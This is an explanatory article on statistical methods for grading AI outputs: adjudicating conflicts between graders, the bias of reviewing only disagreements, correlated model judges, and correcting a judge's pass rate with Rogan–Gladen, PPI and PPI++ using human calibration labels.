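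Human raters should rank highest when the target is a human decision or preference, such as whether a maintainer would merge a patch or which answer a customer prefers, or when they have the expertise, time and evidence to recognise mistakes that the other graders miss. Anthropic suggests testing a task by asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI in companies, lets a measure influence the decision to approve a system only if the experts' kappa is at least 0.6. The annotators who compared answers with a reference would qualify, with 0.80. The physicians who marked HealthBench reached only about 0.36, so *EnterpriseVal* would have the evaluator rewrite the rubric before drawing any conclusion about the system.

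## What should be done when verdicts on one output conflict?

A precedence rule, such as "a pass from the program is final", settles many conflicts without anyone looking at the output. When a conflict falls outside the rule or matters too much to settle by default, someone has to adjudicate, which means reviewing the output again and deciding.

### From conflict to ruling

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete procedure for resolving conflicting verdicts. It tests AI agents on 203 life-science tasks. In 181 of them the agent has to check or analyse a dataset, and most of these contain a planted defect or trap. A program first compares the agent's results with a reference solution, following a rubric stored with the task. A language model then grades the results again from the same material. If the two grades differ, a person examines the recorded evidence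 and makes a ruling, which goes into a ledger.

In one task, the agent measures how much of the genome carries a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad stretches, but the usual software looks for narrow peaks by default and breaks the stretches into fragments. With that default, the software finishes without an error and reports 3.4 million base pairs, compared with 6.4 million in the reference solution. For full marks, the agent must choose a suitable setting, get within 35% of the reference and mention the pitfall. GPT-5.6 Sol did all of this, and the grading program gave it the top grade. A human reviewer then read the record of its work and halved one of its four component scores, which measured how well its conclusions reflected the limits of the analysis. Its final score was 87.1 out of 100.

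Most grades needed no ruling. For GPT-6 Astra, the ledger has 28 rulings on the 181 tasks, though that number depends partly on what counts as a conflict. On the remaining 22 tasks, where agents propose hypotheses, the procedure flagged no disagreements about Astra's scores, but the scores on five tasks differed by too little to trigger a flag.

The stored records also helped the researchers fix an error that no adjudicator would have seen. The software that converted the graders' findings into scores had treated 34 tasks with planted problems as if they had none. Fixing this changed 70 scores, and the researchers didn't have to rerun an agent or grade anything again. The original notes for some early rulings no longer existed, so the researchers reconstructed those rulings from the final totals and labelled them as reconstructions. A ledger is most useful if the adjudicator writes down the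 reason for each ruling at the time.

### Judging first, then reading the reasons

DISCERN's adjudicators check the model's stated reason against the text of the rubric, because a model can add requirements that aren't in the rubric. Suppose it marks down the genome analysis for not giving a margin of error. That might be good advice, but the rubric doesn't ask for it, so the objection fails. If the model's stated reason is instead that the agent analysed the wrong file, the adjudicator can open the file and check, which a score alone wouldn't allow.

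Reading the judge's reason first is risky, though, because people often accept a fluent argument for a wrong answer. It also biases any later estimate of the judge's accuracy. An adjudicator who starts from the judge's verdict will probably agree with it more often, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) addresses this problem in medical testing. Under its definition, a reference standard must classify patients without considering the result of the test under evaluation.

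The adjudicator can avoid this by first marking the output using only the task, the evidence and the rubric, and recording that verdict. The adjudicator then reads the graders' reasons and changes the verdict only if a grader identified something in the evidence or the rubric that the adjudicator had missed. OpenAI's engineers worked in this order when they reviewed flagged coding tasks. Keeping both verdicts lets the evaluator count how often the reasons changed a ruling, and in which grader's favour. Mixing in some outputs on which the graders agreed also helps, because the adjudicator then can't tell which ones are in dispute.

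### What reviewing only the disagreements misses

Disagreements are the obvious place to look for mistakes, since one of two conflicting pass-or-fail verdicts must be wrong. Reviewing them improves the labels, but reviewing only disagreements gives a misleading estimate of the judge's accuracy because it misses cases where both graders are wrong.

Suppose a model judge and a human rater mark the same 1,000 outputs. Each is right 90% of the time, and both are wrong on 5% of the outputs.

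| Invented data | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Judge wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human labels disagree on 100 of 1,000 outputs. A perfect adjudicator reviews these 100, sides with the judge on 50 and corrects those labels, which raises the number of correct labels from 900 to 950. The judge now matches the labels on 950 outputs: the 850 that both got right, the 50 corrected on review and the 50 that both got wrong. It therefore looks 95% accurate when its real accuracy is still 90%. Before the review, it matched the labels 90% of the time, so the review improved the labels but made the estimate of the judge's accuracy worse.

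In general, after a perfect review of the disagreements,

Apparent accuracy = true accuracy + share of outputs on which both graders are wrong

An adjudicator who tossed a coin would also side with the judge on about 50 of the 100 disagreements, so the judge would again look 95% accurate. The FDA makes the same point about coin tosses. Reviewing only the disagreements can add agreements but can't remove any, so the apparent agreement can't fall, however bad the review is.

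Diagnostic researchers call this method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it widely for DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia, where the existing reference test was imperfect. Hadgu criticized the method early on in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). Some researchers replied that the bias in specificity was small. Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* (2001), calling the method biased and unscientific. One of the FDA's objections is that the new test helps decide which patients' results are rechecked, and so helps create the standard that researchers judge it against.

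The guidance gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an existing one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, run only on the other nine, shows that the new test was right about eight. If researchers correct the existing test's results for those eight, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 97.8%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, six of whom had the condition. The new test actually detected 44 of 51, or 86.3%.

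The method's defenders reasonably argued that leaving the labels alone can be worse. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 98% that appears to have only 67.1% because of errors in the reference. They show that revised estimates are always higher than unrevised ones, but that either can be closer to the truth. If a judge is 99% accurate, the human labels are 90% accurate and the two are never wrong together, the judge at first appears to be 89% accurate, and a perfect review of the disagreements gives the correct 99%. But an evaluator can't know that the graders share no errors without checking some of the cases where they agree.

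Medical researchers still handle disagreements between tests differently. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) reports 86 disagreements between a new test and an established one. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases, but the researchers didn't reclassify any result, because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it could be wrong too. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), the researchers also retested the disagreements, but used the result shared by two of the three tests as the reference. People evaluating AI do much the same as this second study when they ask a third model to break ties and then report how often the judge matched the final labels.

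### Reviewing a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the invented example, the adjudicator could review all 100 disagreements and 200 of the 900 agreements. On average, about 11 of those 200 would be shared mistakes. Each reviewed agreement represents 4.5 of the 900, so the evaluator would estimate about 50 shared mistakes. Adding the 50 disagreements in which the judge was wrong gives about 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, or an accuracy of 90%. With this sample size, the estimate would usually fall between 87% and 93%.

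The evaluator has to apply those weights because the review deliberately oversamples disagreements. An unweighted count of the judge's correct verdicts among the 300 reviewed outputs would give an accuracy of about 80%. If the adjudicator finds no shared mistakes in a random sample of 300 agreements, the true rate of shared mistakes among all agreements is probably below 1%.

Hawkins and colleagues show how to estimate sensitivity from such a sample. In their invented example, two tests sort 3,000 specimens into four groups, and a perfect method then checks 200 from each.

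| New test | Existing test | Share of specimens | Truly positive in the sample | Share × truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.600 | 95% | 0.570 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.200 | 40% | 0.080 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.067 | 15% | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.133 | 15% | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to 0.68, the estimated share of specimens that are truly positive. The new test was positive for 0.570 + 0.080 = 0.65 of that 0.68, so its sensitivity is 0.65/0.68, or 95.6%. Its sensitivity would have appeared to be 90% if measured against the existing test alone. The 800 checks give about as precise an estimate as 1,450 checks on randomly chosen specimens would. The same calculation works for AI outputs, with "pass" in place of "positive", as long as the adjudicator's verdicts are trustworthy.

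DISCERN's procedure for data and analysis tasks sends only disagreements between the program and the model to a person. This corrects scores efficiently, but if both make the same mistake, the score stays wrong. The ledger's rulings alone aren't enough to tell how often that happens.

### Why more votes may add little

Adding model judges to settle a conflict without a person helps less than their number suggests, because the judges aren't independent. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters are independent and each is right more often than not. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites a finding that nine leading model judges are worth about two independent votes.

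The finding comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people. For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer, then calculated the correlation between every two judges' records. The number of effective votes is

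*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. This is the usual formula from survey statistics for how much less information a sample provides when its members are similar. It comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance by *n*, but if every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance is divided only by *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

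Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between pairs of judges, so nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would count as 1.95 and a hundred as 2.52. The total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.56, however many judges were added. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. A second method that doesn't make this assumption gave 2.16 for the nine judges.

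The effective number describes only variance, but the panel's accuracy was also disappointing. Its majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires correct labels.

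Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would almost never be unanimous and wrong, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where they disagreed.

Some of these "errors" may be legitimate readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a narrow human majority isn't necessarily right. But the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a set of answer comparisons with fixed correct labels. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among equally difficult pairs, the average correlation fell to 0.06, so shared difficulty doesn't explain the result either.

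Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the correlation may be different for newer panels. An evaluator can calculate it from a calibration set, and Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. The verdicts alone are not enough to calculate it, because the formula uses the correlation between errors, and judges can also agree because they are right.

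When two model judges disagree about whether an agent booked a flight, checking the airline's database is more useful than asking seven more models to read the conversation.

### Estimating errors without a trusted label

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate graders' error rates from their verdicts alone. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels, often the majority vote, and calculates each grader's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to calculate how likely each output is to be good, giving more weight to graders who seem reliable. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

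Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough if they mark two groups of outputs with different success rates. In each group, the evaluator observes how often both graders pass an output, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does. These four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, six in all. The evaluator can use them to solve for six unknowns, which are the two graders' sensitivities and specificities and the two groups' success rates.

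Both methods assume that once the true status of an output is fixed, one grader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is the success rate, and *s* and *c* again stand for sensitivity and specificity, then

*P*(both pass) = *p* *s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)

Hawkins and colleagues call this assumption highly questionable in most cases. To see how much it matters, suppose the judge and the human rater from the earlier example mark the outputs of two systems. Each grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and both are wrong together on 5% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones.

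| Invented data | Both pass | Only judge passes | Only human passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 80% truly good | 69% | 5% | 5% | 21% |
| System B, 40% truly good | 37% | 5% | 5% | 53% |

Hui and Walter's equations can be solved exactly for these figures, giving both graders a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7%. That is nearly as misleading as reviewing only the disagreements. Independent graders who were each right 90% of the time would disagree on 18% of outputs, but these two disagree on only 10%. The model doesn't allow for shared errors, so the extra agreement raises its estimates of the graders' accuracy. Because the model fits the data perfectly, the evaluator couldn't detect the problem from the verdicts. Its estimates of the systems' success rates, 77% and 41%, are nearly right.

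Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness, because judges with the same bias will agree with each other and the method will tend to count them as reliable. When Kohli applied it to the nine judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset, rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another and hardly changed on the other two. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which a method that allows for correlated judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks, so better models of the errors may help somewhat.

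Such models need extra information. Hui and Walter's design supplies only six numbers, which is too few if even one correlation is added as a seventh unknown. More graders supply more data, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different sensitivities and specificities. It recommends reporting the results of several models. A range of estimates reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, though trusted labels on a random sample of outputs would give the evaluator a way to choose between the models.

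### When to change the test or the rubric

An adjudicator sometimes finds that a grader applied its instructions correctly but the instructions were wrong. Gupta and Joshi separate a grader's errors from errors in the specification, and point out that a better judge fixes only the grader's errors. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model on a strong judge's rubric scores. Other judges, without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge may have applied the rubric well, but the rubric seems to have left out much of what made an answer good.

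Answer keys can be just as faulty. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of problems on turning questions into database queries, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked reasoning steps. If the key is wrong, overturning the verdict on one output doesn't correct the marks other systems received on the same question.

The reasons in the ledger can show which kind of problem an evaluator has. If a judge misread one answer, correcting that verdict is enough. If several systems fail the same test for using a different function name, the test needs to change. If adjudicators agree that a judge's objection is sensible but keep rejecting it because the rubric doesn't mention it, the rubric probably omits part of the target. If careful adjudicators reach different rulings from the same evidence, the rubric may not define the target well enough to be applied.

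An evaluator who changes a test or rubric should use the new version to regrade every output, including those on which the graders agreed. Otherwise the correction benefits only the systems whose conflicts were noticed. The evaluator should also keep the old scores so that readers can see how much of a change in a system's score came from the grading. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues kept the old scores when they corrected DISCERN's scoring.

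Some outputs will remain undecided because the task never specified what should happen. Dropping them can bias the result. For medical tests with unclear results, one option the FDA suggests is to do the calculations twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. In the same way, an evaluator with 700 passes, 270 failures and 30 undecided outputs can report a success rate between 70% and 73%.

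## How can a cheap grader's scores be corrected against a better one?

To estimate how often a system succeeds on thousands of tasks, a developer can have a model judge mark every output, have people mark a few hundred of the same outputs, and use the comparison to correct the judge's total. Adjudicating every output individually would be too slow.

### From pass rate to success rate

Suppose that a share *t* of the outputs is truly good. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the good outputs (its sensitivity) and fails a share *q*₀ of the bad ones (its specificity), so it passes 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones. Its overall pass rate is

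*p* = *q*₁*t* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*)

Collecting the terms in *t* turns this into *p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*t* + (1 − *q*₀). The developer knows *p* and wants *t*, so the last step is to subtract 1 − *q*₀ and divide:

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applied it to model judges. The correction divides by Youden's J, so it cannot be calculated when J is zero.

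If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of 1,000 outputs, the corrected success rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. At that rate, the judge would pass 450 of the 500 good outputs and 150 of the 500 bad ones, which adds up to the observed 600.

Like the invented grader from the first section, this judge overstates the success of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. Its two kinds of error cancel when

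*t* = (1 − *q*₀)/[(1 − *q*₀) + (1 − *q*₁)]

which is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, for this judge.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Someone who treated the judge as perfect would report 60% with a 95% interval of ±3 percentage points, which doesn't include the true rate of 50%. A valid interval has to allow for the fact that the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose people marked 100 good and 100 bad outputs to measure them. An error in the judge's pass rate changes the corrected rate by 1/J times as much. An error in the specificity changes it by (1 − *t*)/J times as much, because specificity affects only the bad outputs, and an error in the sensitivity by *t*/J times as much. Squaring these factors and adding the parts gives

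variance of *t* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge marked. The calibration set, which both the judge and people marked, contains *m*₀ bad outputs and *m*₁ good ones.

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 judge verdicts | 0.000240 | 24% |
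| Specificity, from 100 bad outputs | 0.000525 | 53% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 good outputs | 0.000225 | 23% |

The terms add up to 0.00099. Dividing by J² (0.36) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.052, so the 95% interval is about ±0.103, more than three times as wide as the naive one. About half of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. Running the judge on an unlimited number of outputs would narrow the interval only to ±0.089. Having people mark another 100 bad outputs would narrow it slightly more, to ±0.088, while another 100 good ones would narrow it only to ±0.097.

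The best split of the human labels depends on the system. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the ratio of bad to good outputs that minimises the variance:

*m*₀ : *m*₁ = (1 − *t*)√(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)) : *t*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁))

In the example this means 121 bad outputs and 79 good ones, which barely changes the interval. But for a system that succeeds only 10% of the time, the best split is 186 to 14, which narrows the interval from ±0.144 to ±0.114. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten outputs of each kind to get rough error rates, then using those rates to choose the rest. However, nobody knows which outputs are bad before marking them, so if a system succeeds 95% of the time, finding 100 bad outputs takes about 2,000 human verdicts.

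The simple formula can mislead when the calibration set is small. If the judge makes no mistakes on ten bad outputs, the formula gives it a specificity of 100% with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each calibration count. Their interval for the example runs from about 39% to 60%. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 success rates, with the same error rates and sample sizes as the example. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few success rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

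With very few labels, the correction can produce an impossible rate, because the numerator is negative whenever the judge's pass rate is lower than its estimated rate of false acceptances. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had this problem when measuring how often language models recommend products and films that aren't in a catalogue. A model judge compared each title with the catalogue, and Ravikumar checked 201 of its verdicts by hand. Only three of the hand-checked films were missing from the catalogue, so the estimate of the judge's specificity on films used just three cases, and three of the four corrected rates for films were below zero. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

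An evaluator who can't correct a rate needs a grader whose false acceptances and false rejections roughly cancel. Ravikumar's judge made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, so it understated the share of titles that are in the catalogue by 4 points overall. A common text-matching rule had a respectable F1 score of 0.857, against the judge's 0.904, but it overstated that share by 28 points on toys. Errors cancel partly by luck, because the balance depends on how many titles are really in the catalogue.

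### Correcting a count of matching criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They wanted to know how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism. Comparing the criticisms of each paper produced 65,704 pairs, too many to read, so they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the two criticisms in each pair matched.

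People had classified the 164 pairs in the calibration set. The judge correctly identified 61 of the 70 matching pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs, a specificity of 0.968. The corrected share of matching pairs is therefore *t* = (*p* − 0.032)/0.840, where *p* is the share the judge labels as matching.

| Who made the two criticisms | Judge's raw rate of matches | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
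|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction hardly changed the rate for AI reviewers because this judge's false matches and missed matches cancel out when the rate is about 20%. The rate for human reviewers is far below 20%, so false matches made up a large part of it, and the correction nearly halved it. In the raw figures, AI reviewers repeat each other about three and a half times as often as human reviewers do, and after correction about six times as often.

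The "six times" ratio is uncertain because it depends on only three false matches among 94 calibration pairs. If the judge had made six, its estimated false-match rate would have exceeded the 6.0% match rate it reported for human reviewers, and their corrected rate would have been zero. To calculate an interval that reflects this uncertainty, Kim and colleagues drew 82 papers with replacement, drew new values for the sensitivity and specificity, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. The intervals for human and AI reviewers don't overlap, so it seems safe to conclude that AI reviewers repeat each other more, but not that they do so six times as often.

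The calibration set had no pairs in which people wrote both criticisms, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on such pairs as on the others. They call this assumption plausible but untested, and the interval doesn't account for the risk that it is wrong.

### Adding the measured difference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If people marked a random sample of the outputs, the labels also show directly how often the system succeeds. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, uses this information. It starts with the judge's pass rate and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the outputs that both marked:

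*t* = judge's pass rate on the other outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the shared outputs

Suppose a person passes 52% of 200 random outputs, while the judge passes 62% of the same 200 and 60% of another 1,000. The PPI estimate of the human pass rate is 60% + (52% − 62%) = 50%.

The same calculation can start from the human figure. The judge passed 2 points more of the shared outputs than of the others, which suggests that the shared outputs happened to be slightly better than average, so PPI lowers the human figure of 52% by 2 points. But a judge this unreliable doesn't deserve so much trust, since some of the 2 points could be its own noise. An improved version, PPI++, applies only part of the adjustment:

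*t* = human pass rate on the shared outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − judge's pass rate on the shared outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict whether outputs are good. In the example, when half of the outputs are good, 75% of those the judge passes are good, compared with 12.5% of those it fails, a difference of 0.625. Multiplying this by the share of outputs that only the judge graded, 1,000/1,200, gives a λ of 0.52, which produces an estimate of 51%.

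Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is more precise than PPI, and PPI more precise than Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. Their variance formulas give these 95% intervals for the example, with 200 random human labels and 1,000 further judge verdicts:

| Method | Interval |
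|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.103 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| PPI | ±0.068 |
| PPI++ | ±0.057 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than throwing away the judge's verdicts and counting the human ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on public votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes for calibration, which left 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are useless because they cover at least three quarters of all possible win rates. Even the PPI++ intervals are wider than a standard interval from the 41 to 49 votes alone, which would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores added little information to the human labels.

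Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the calibration set is not a random sample of the outputs. Suppose 75% of the calibration outputs are good. The example judge also passes 75% of them, so the measured difference between human and judge pass rates is zero. PPI would then leave the judge's pass rate of 60% on the full set of outputs uncorrected, although the true rate is 50%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%, because all it takes from the calibration set is the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad ones. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Evaluators who choose their calibration outputs to include enough failures therefore need Rogan–Gladen, or a version of PPI++ that weights the labels to undo the selection. PPI++ is the better choice for those who can label a fresh random sample for each system.

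### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit this error by restricting those rates to a plausible range. Their method searches for the success rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the human and judge verdicts together, while keeping the error rates within that range.

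The bounds can come from earlier knowledge of the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculated them from the labels, as the range that should contain each rate with 75% probability. For example, if a judge passes 90 of 100 good outputs, the search would keep its sensitivity between about 0.86 and 0.93. The range widens when there are fewer labels.

The bounds make the estimate less variable but can bias it. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. Applying the method separately to outputs the judge scored with higher and lower confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Since the error is squared, a 9% reduction is equivalent to an interval about 5% narrower.

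If the true error rate lies outside a fixed bound, the resulting bias remains no matter how many outputs people and the judge mark. An evaluator who borrows a narrow bound from another study risks this bias for a fairly small gain.

### From the judge to raters to experts

So far this section has treated the human labels as correct. If they came from ordinary raters but the aim is to estimate what experts would decide, the corrected rate still contains the raters' errors. The evaluator can add a second calibration step, as laboratories do, by calibrating the judge against the raters and the raters against experts.

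J is the chance that a grader passes a good output minus the chance that it passes a bad one. Let *s* and *c* be the raters' sensitivity and specificity against the experts. Let *a* be the chance that the judge passes an output the raters passed, and *b* the chance that it passes one they failed. If the judge's verdict depends only on the raters' label, then

*P*(judge passes | experts pass) = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

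*P*(judge passes | experts fail) = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

J (judge against experts) = (*s* + *c* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

The judge's J against the experts is the raters' J against the experts multiplied by the judge's J against the raters. If the raters' J is 0.8 and the judge's is 0.6, the product is only 0.48.

Suppose the raters have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 against the experts, and the judge has the same error rates against the raters as before. If the judge passes 72% of the outputs, the raters would pass (0.72 − 0.30)/0.6 = 70%, and the experts (0.70 − 0.10)/0.8 = 75%. With 1,000 judge verdicts and 100 good and 100 bad outputs for each calibration, the interval is ±0.09 after the first step and ±0.13 after the second. Each step adds uncertainty, as in a laboratory's calibration chain, and also magnifies the uncertainty already present,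 because the correction divides by J, which is less than 1.

The multiplication relies on a strong assumption that, among the outputs the raters passed, the judge is equally likely to pass those the experts would accept and those they would reject. A judge that detects errors the raters miss would violate this assumption. For example, if half of the outputs are good, a judge that always agreed with the experts would have a J of 0.8 against these raters. Multiplying by the raters' 0.8 would give 0.64, although the judge's J against the experts is 1. Multiplying would instead overestimate the judge's J if the answers that fool the raters are especially likely to fool the judge, as persuasive wrong answers might be. To test the assumption, experts can mark some outputs that both the raters and the judge have marked. Once experts have marked enough of these outputs, the evaluator can calibrate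 the judge against them directly, without relying on the raters.

### When marking by hand is better

If a benchmark has only a few hundred outputs and people can mark them all, the evaluator doesn't need a model judge to estimate the score. For larger sets, the evaluator has to decide whether to use the available human labels to measure the judge's errors or to measure the system directly.

For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues worked out the answer on the generous assumption that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition gives the following ranges:

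| Sensitivity and specificity | J | True success rates at which using the judge is more precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.86 | 0.72 | 37–63% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 17–83% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 6–94% |

The judge is least useful when a system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In those cases, a small random sample already gives a precise estimate, and a small mistake in estimating the judge's error rates can be as large as the rate the evaluator wants to measure.

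Many current judges fall outside these ranges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, another public arena, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini beat human labels alone. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels required in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and system, and it never did so on 1,000 questions with images. These judges had to decide whether an answer was right without seeing the correct one, so a judge that is given the correct answer might do better.

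A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it will save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate. Choi and colleagues calculate that correcting this judge would take four times as many human labels as marking a random sample. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, would reduce the number of labels by about a third.

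Judge verdicts also cost money. At October 2026 prices, using the judge saved money in the most favourable of the six pairings if a human label cost more than about $0.09, but in the least favourable only if a label cost more than $21.55. The lawyers who marked legal work cost about $16 a judgment, so at their rate the judge would not have saved money in the least favourable pairing. These estimates leave out the cost of finding enough good and bad outputs for calibration.

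PPI++ changes the comparison because it can fall back on the human labels when the judge is poor. In large samples it is therefore never less precise than those labels alone, though estimating λ from a few dozen labels can cancel a small gain. Its variance is that of the human labels multiplied by

1 − ρ² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge, *m* is the number of human labels and *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge marked. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels become worth about 291. With unlimited judge verdicts, they would be worth 320.

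Even a modest correlation between judge and human ratings reduces the number of human reviews needed, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues, but the reduction can be tiny. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' ratings with workers' ratings, the squared correlation (ρ²) was at most 0.085, so the judge could narrow an interval by no more than about 4%. In practice, the median improvement was zero. Correcting the judges' scores removed nearly all of their average bias in predicting how often workers would find the AI's work acceptable, but so did using a constant fitted to the workers' ratings without any judge. A corrected average that matches the human average is therefore no evidence that the judge contributed anything.

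Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions they measured in practice were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest systems, because no clearly better model is available to judge them.

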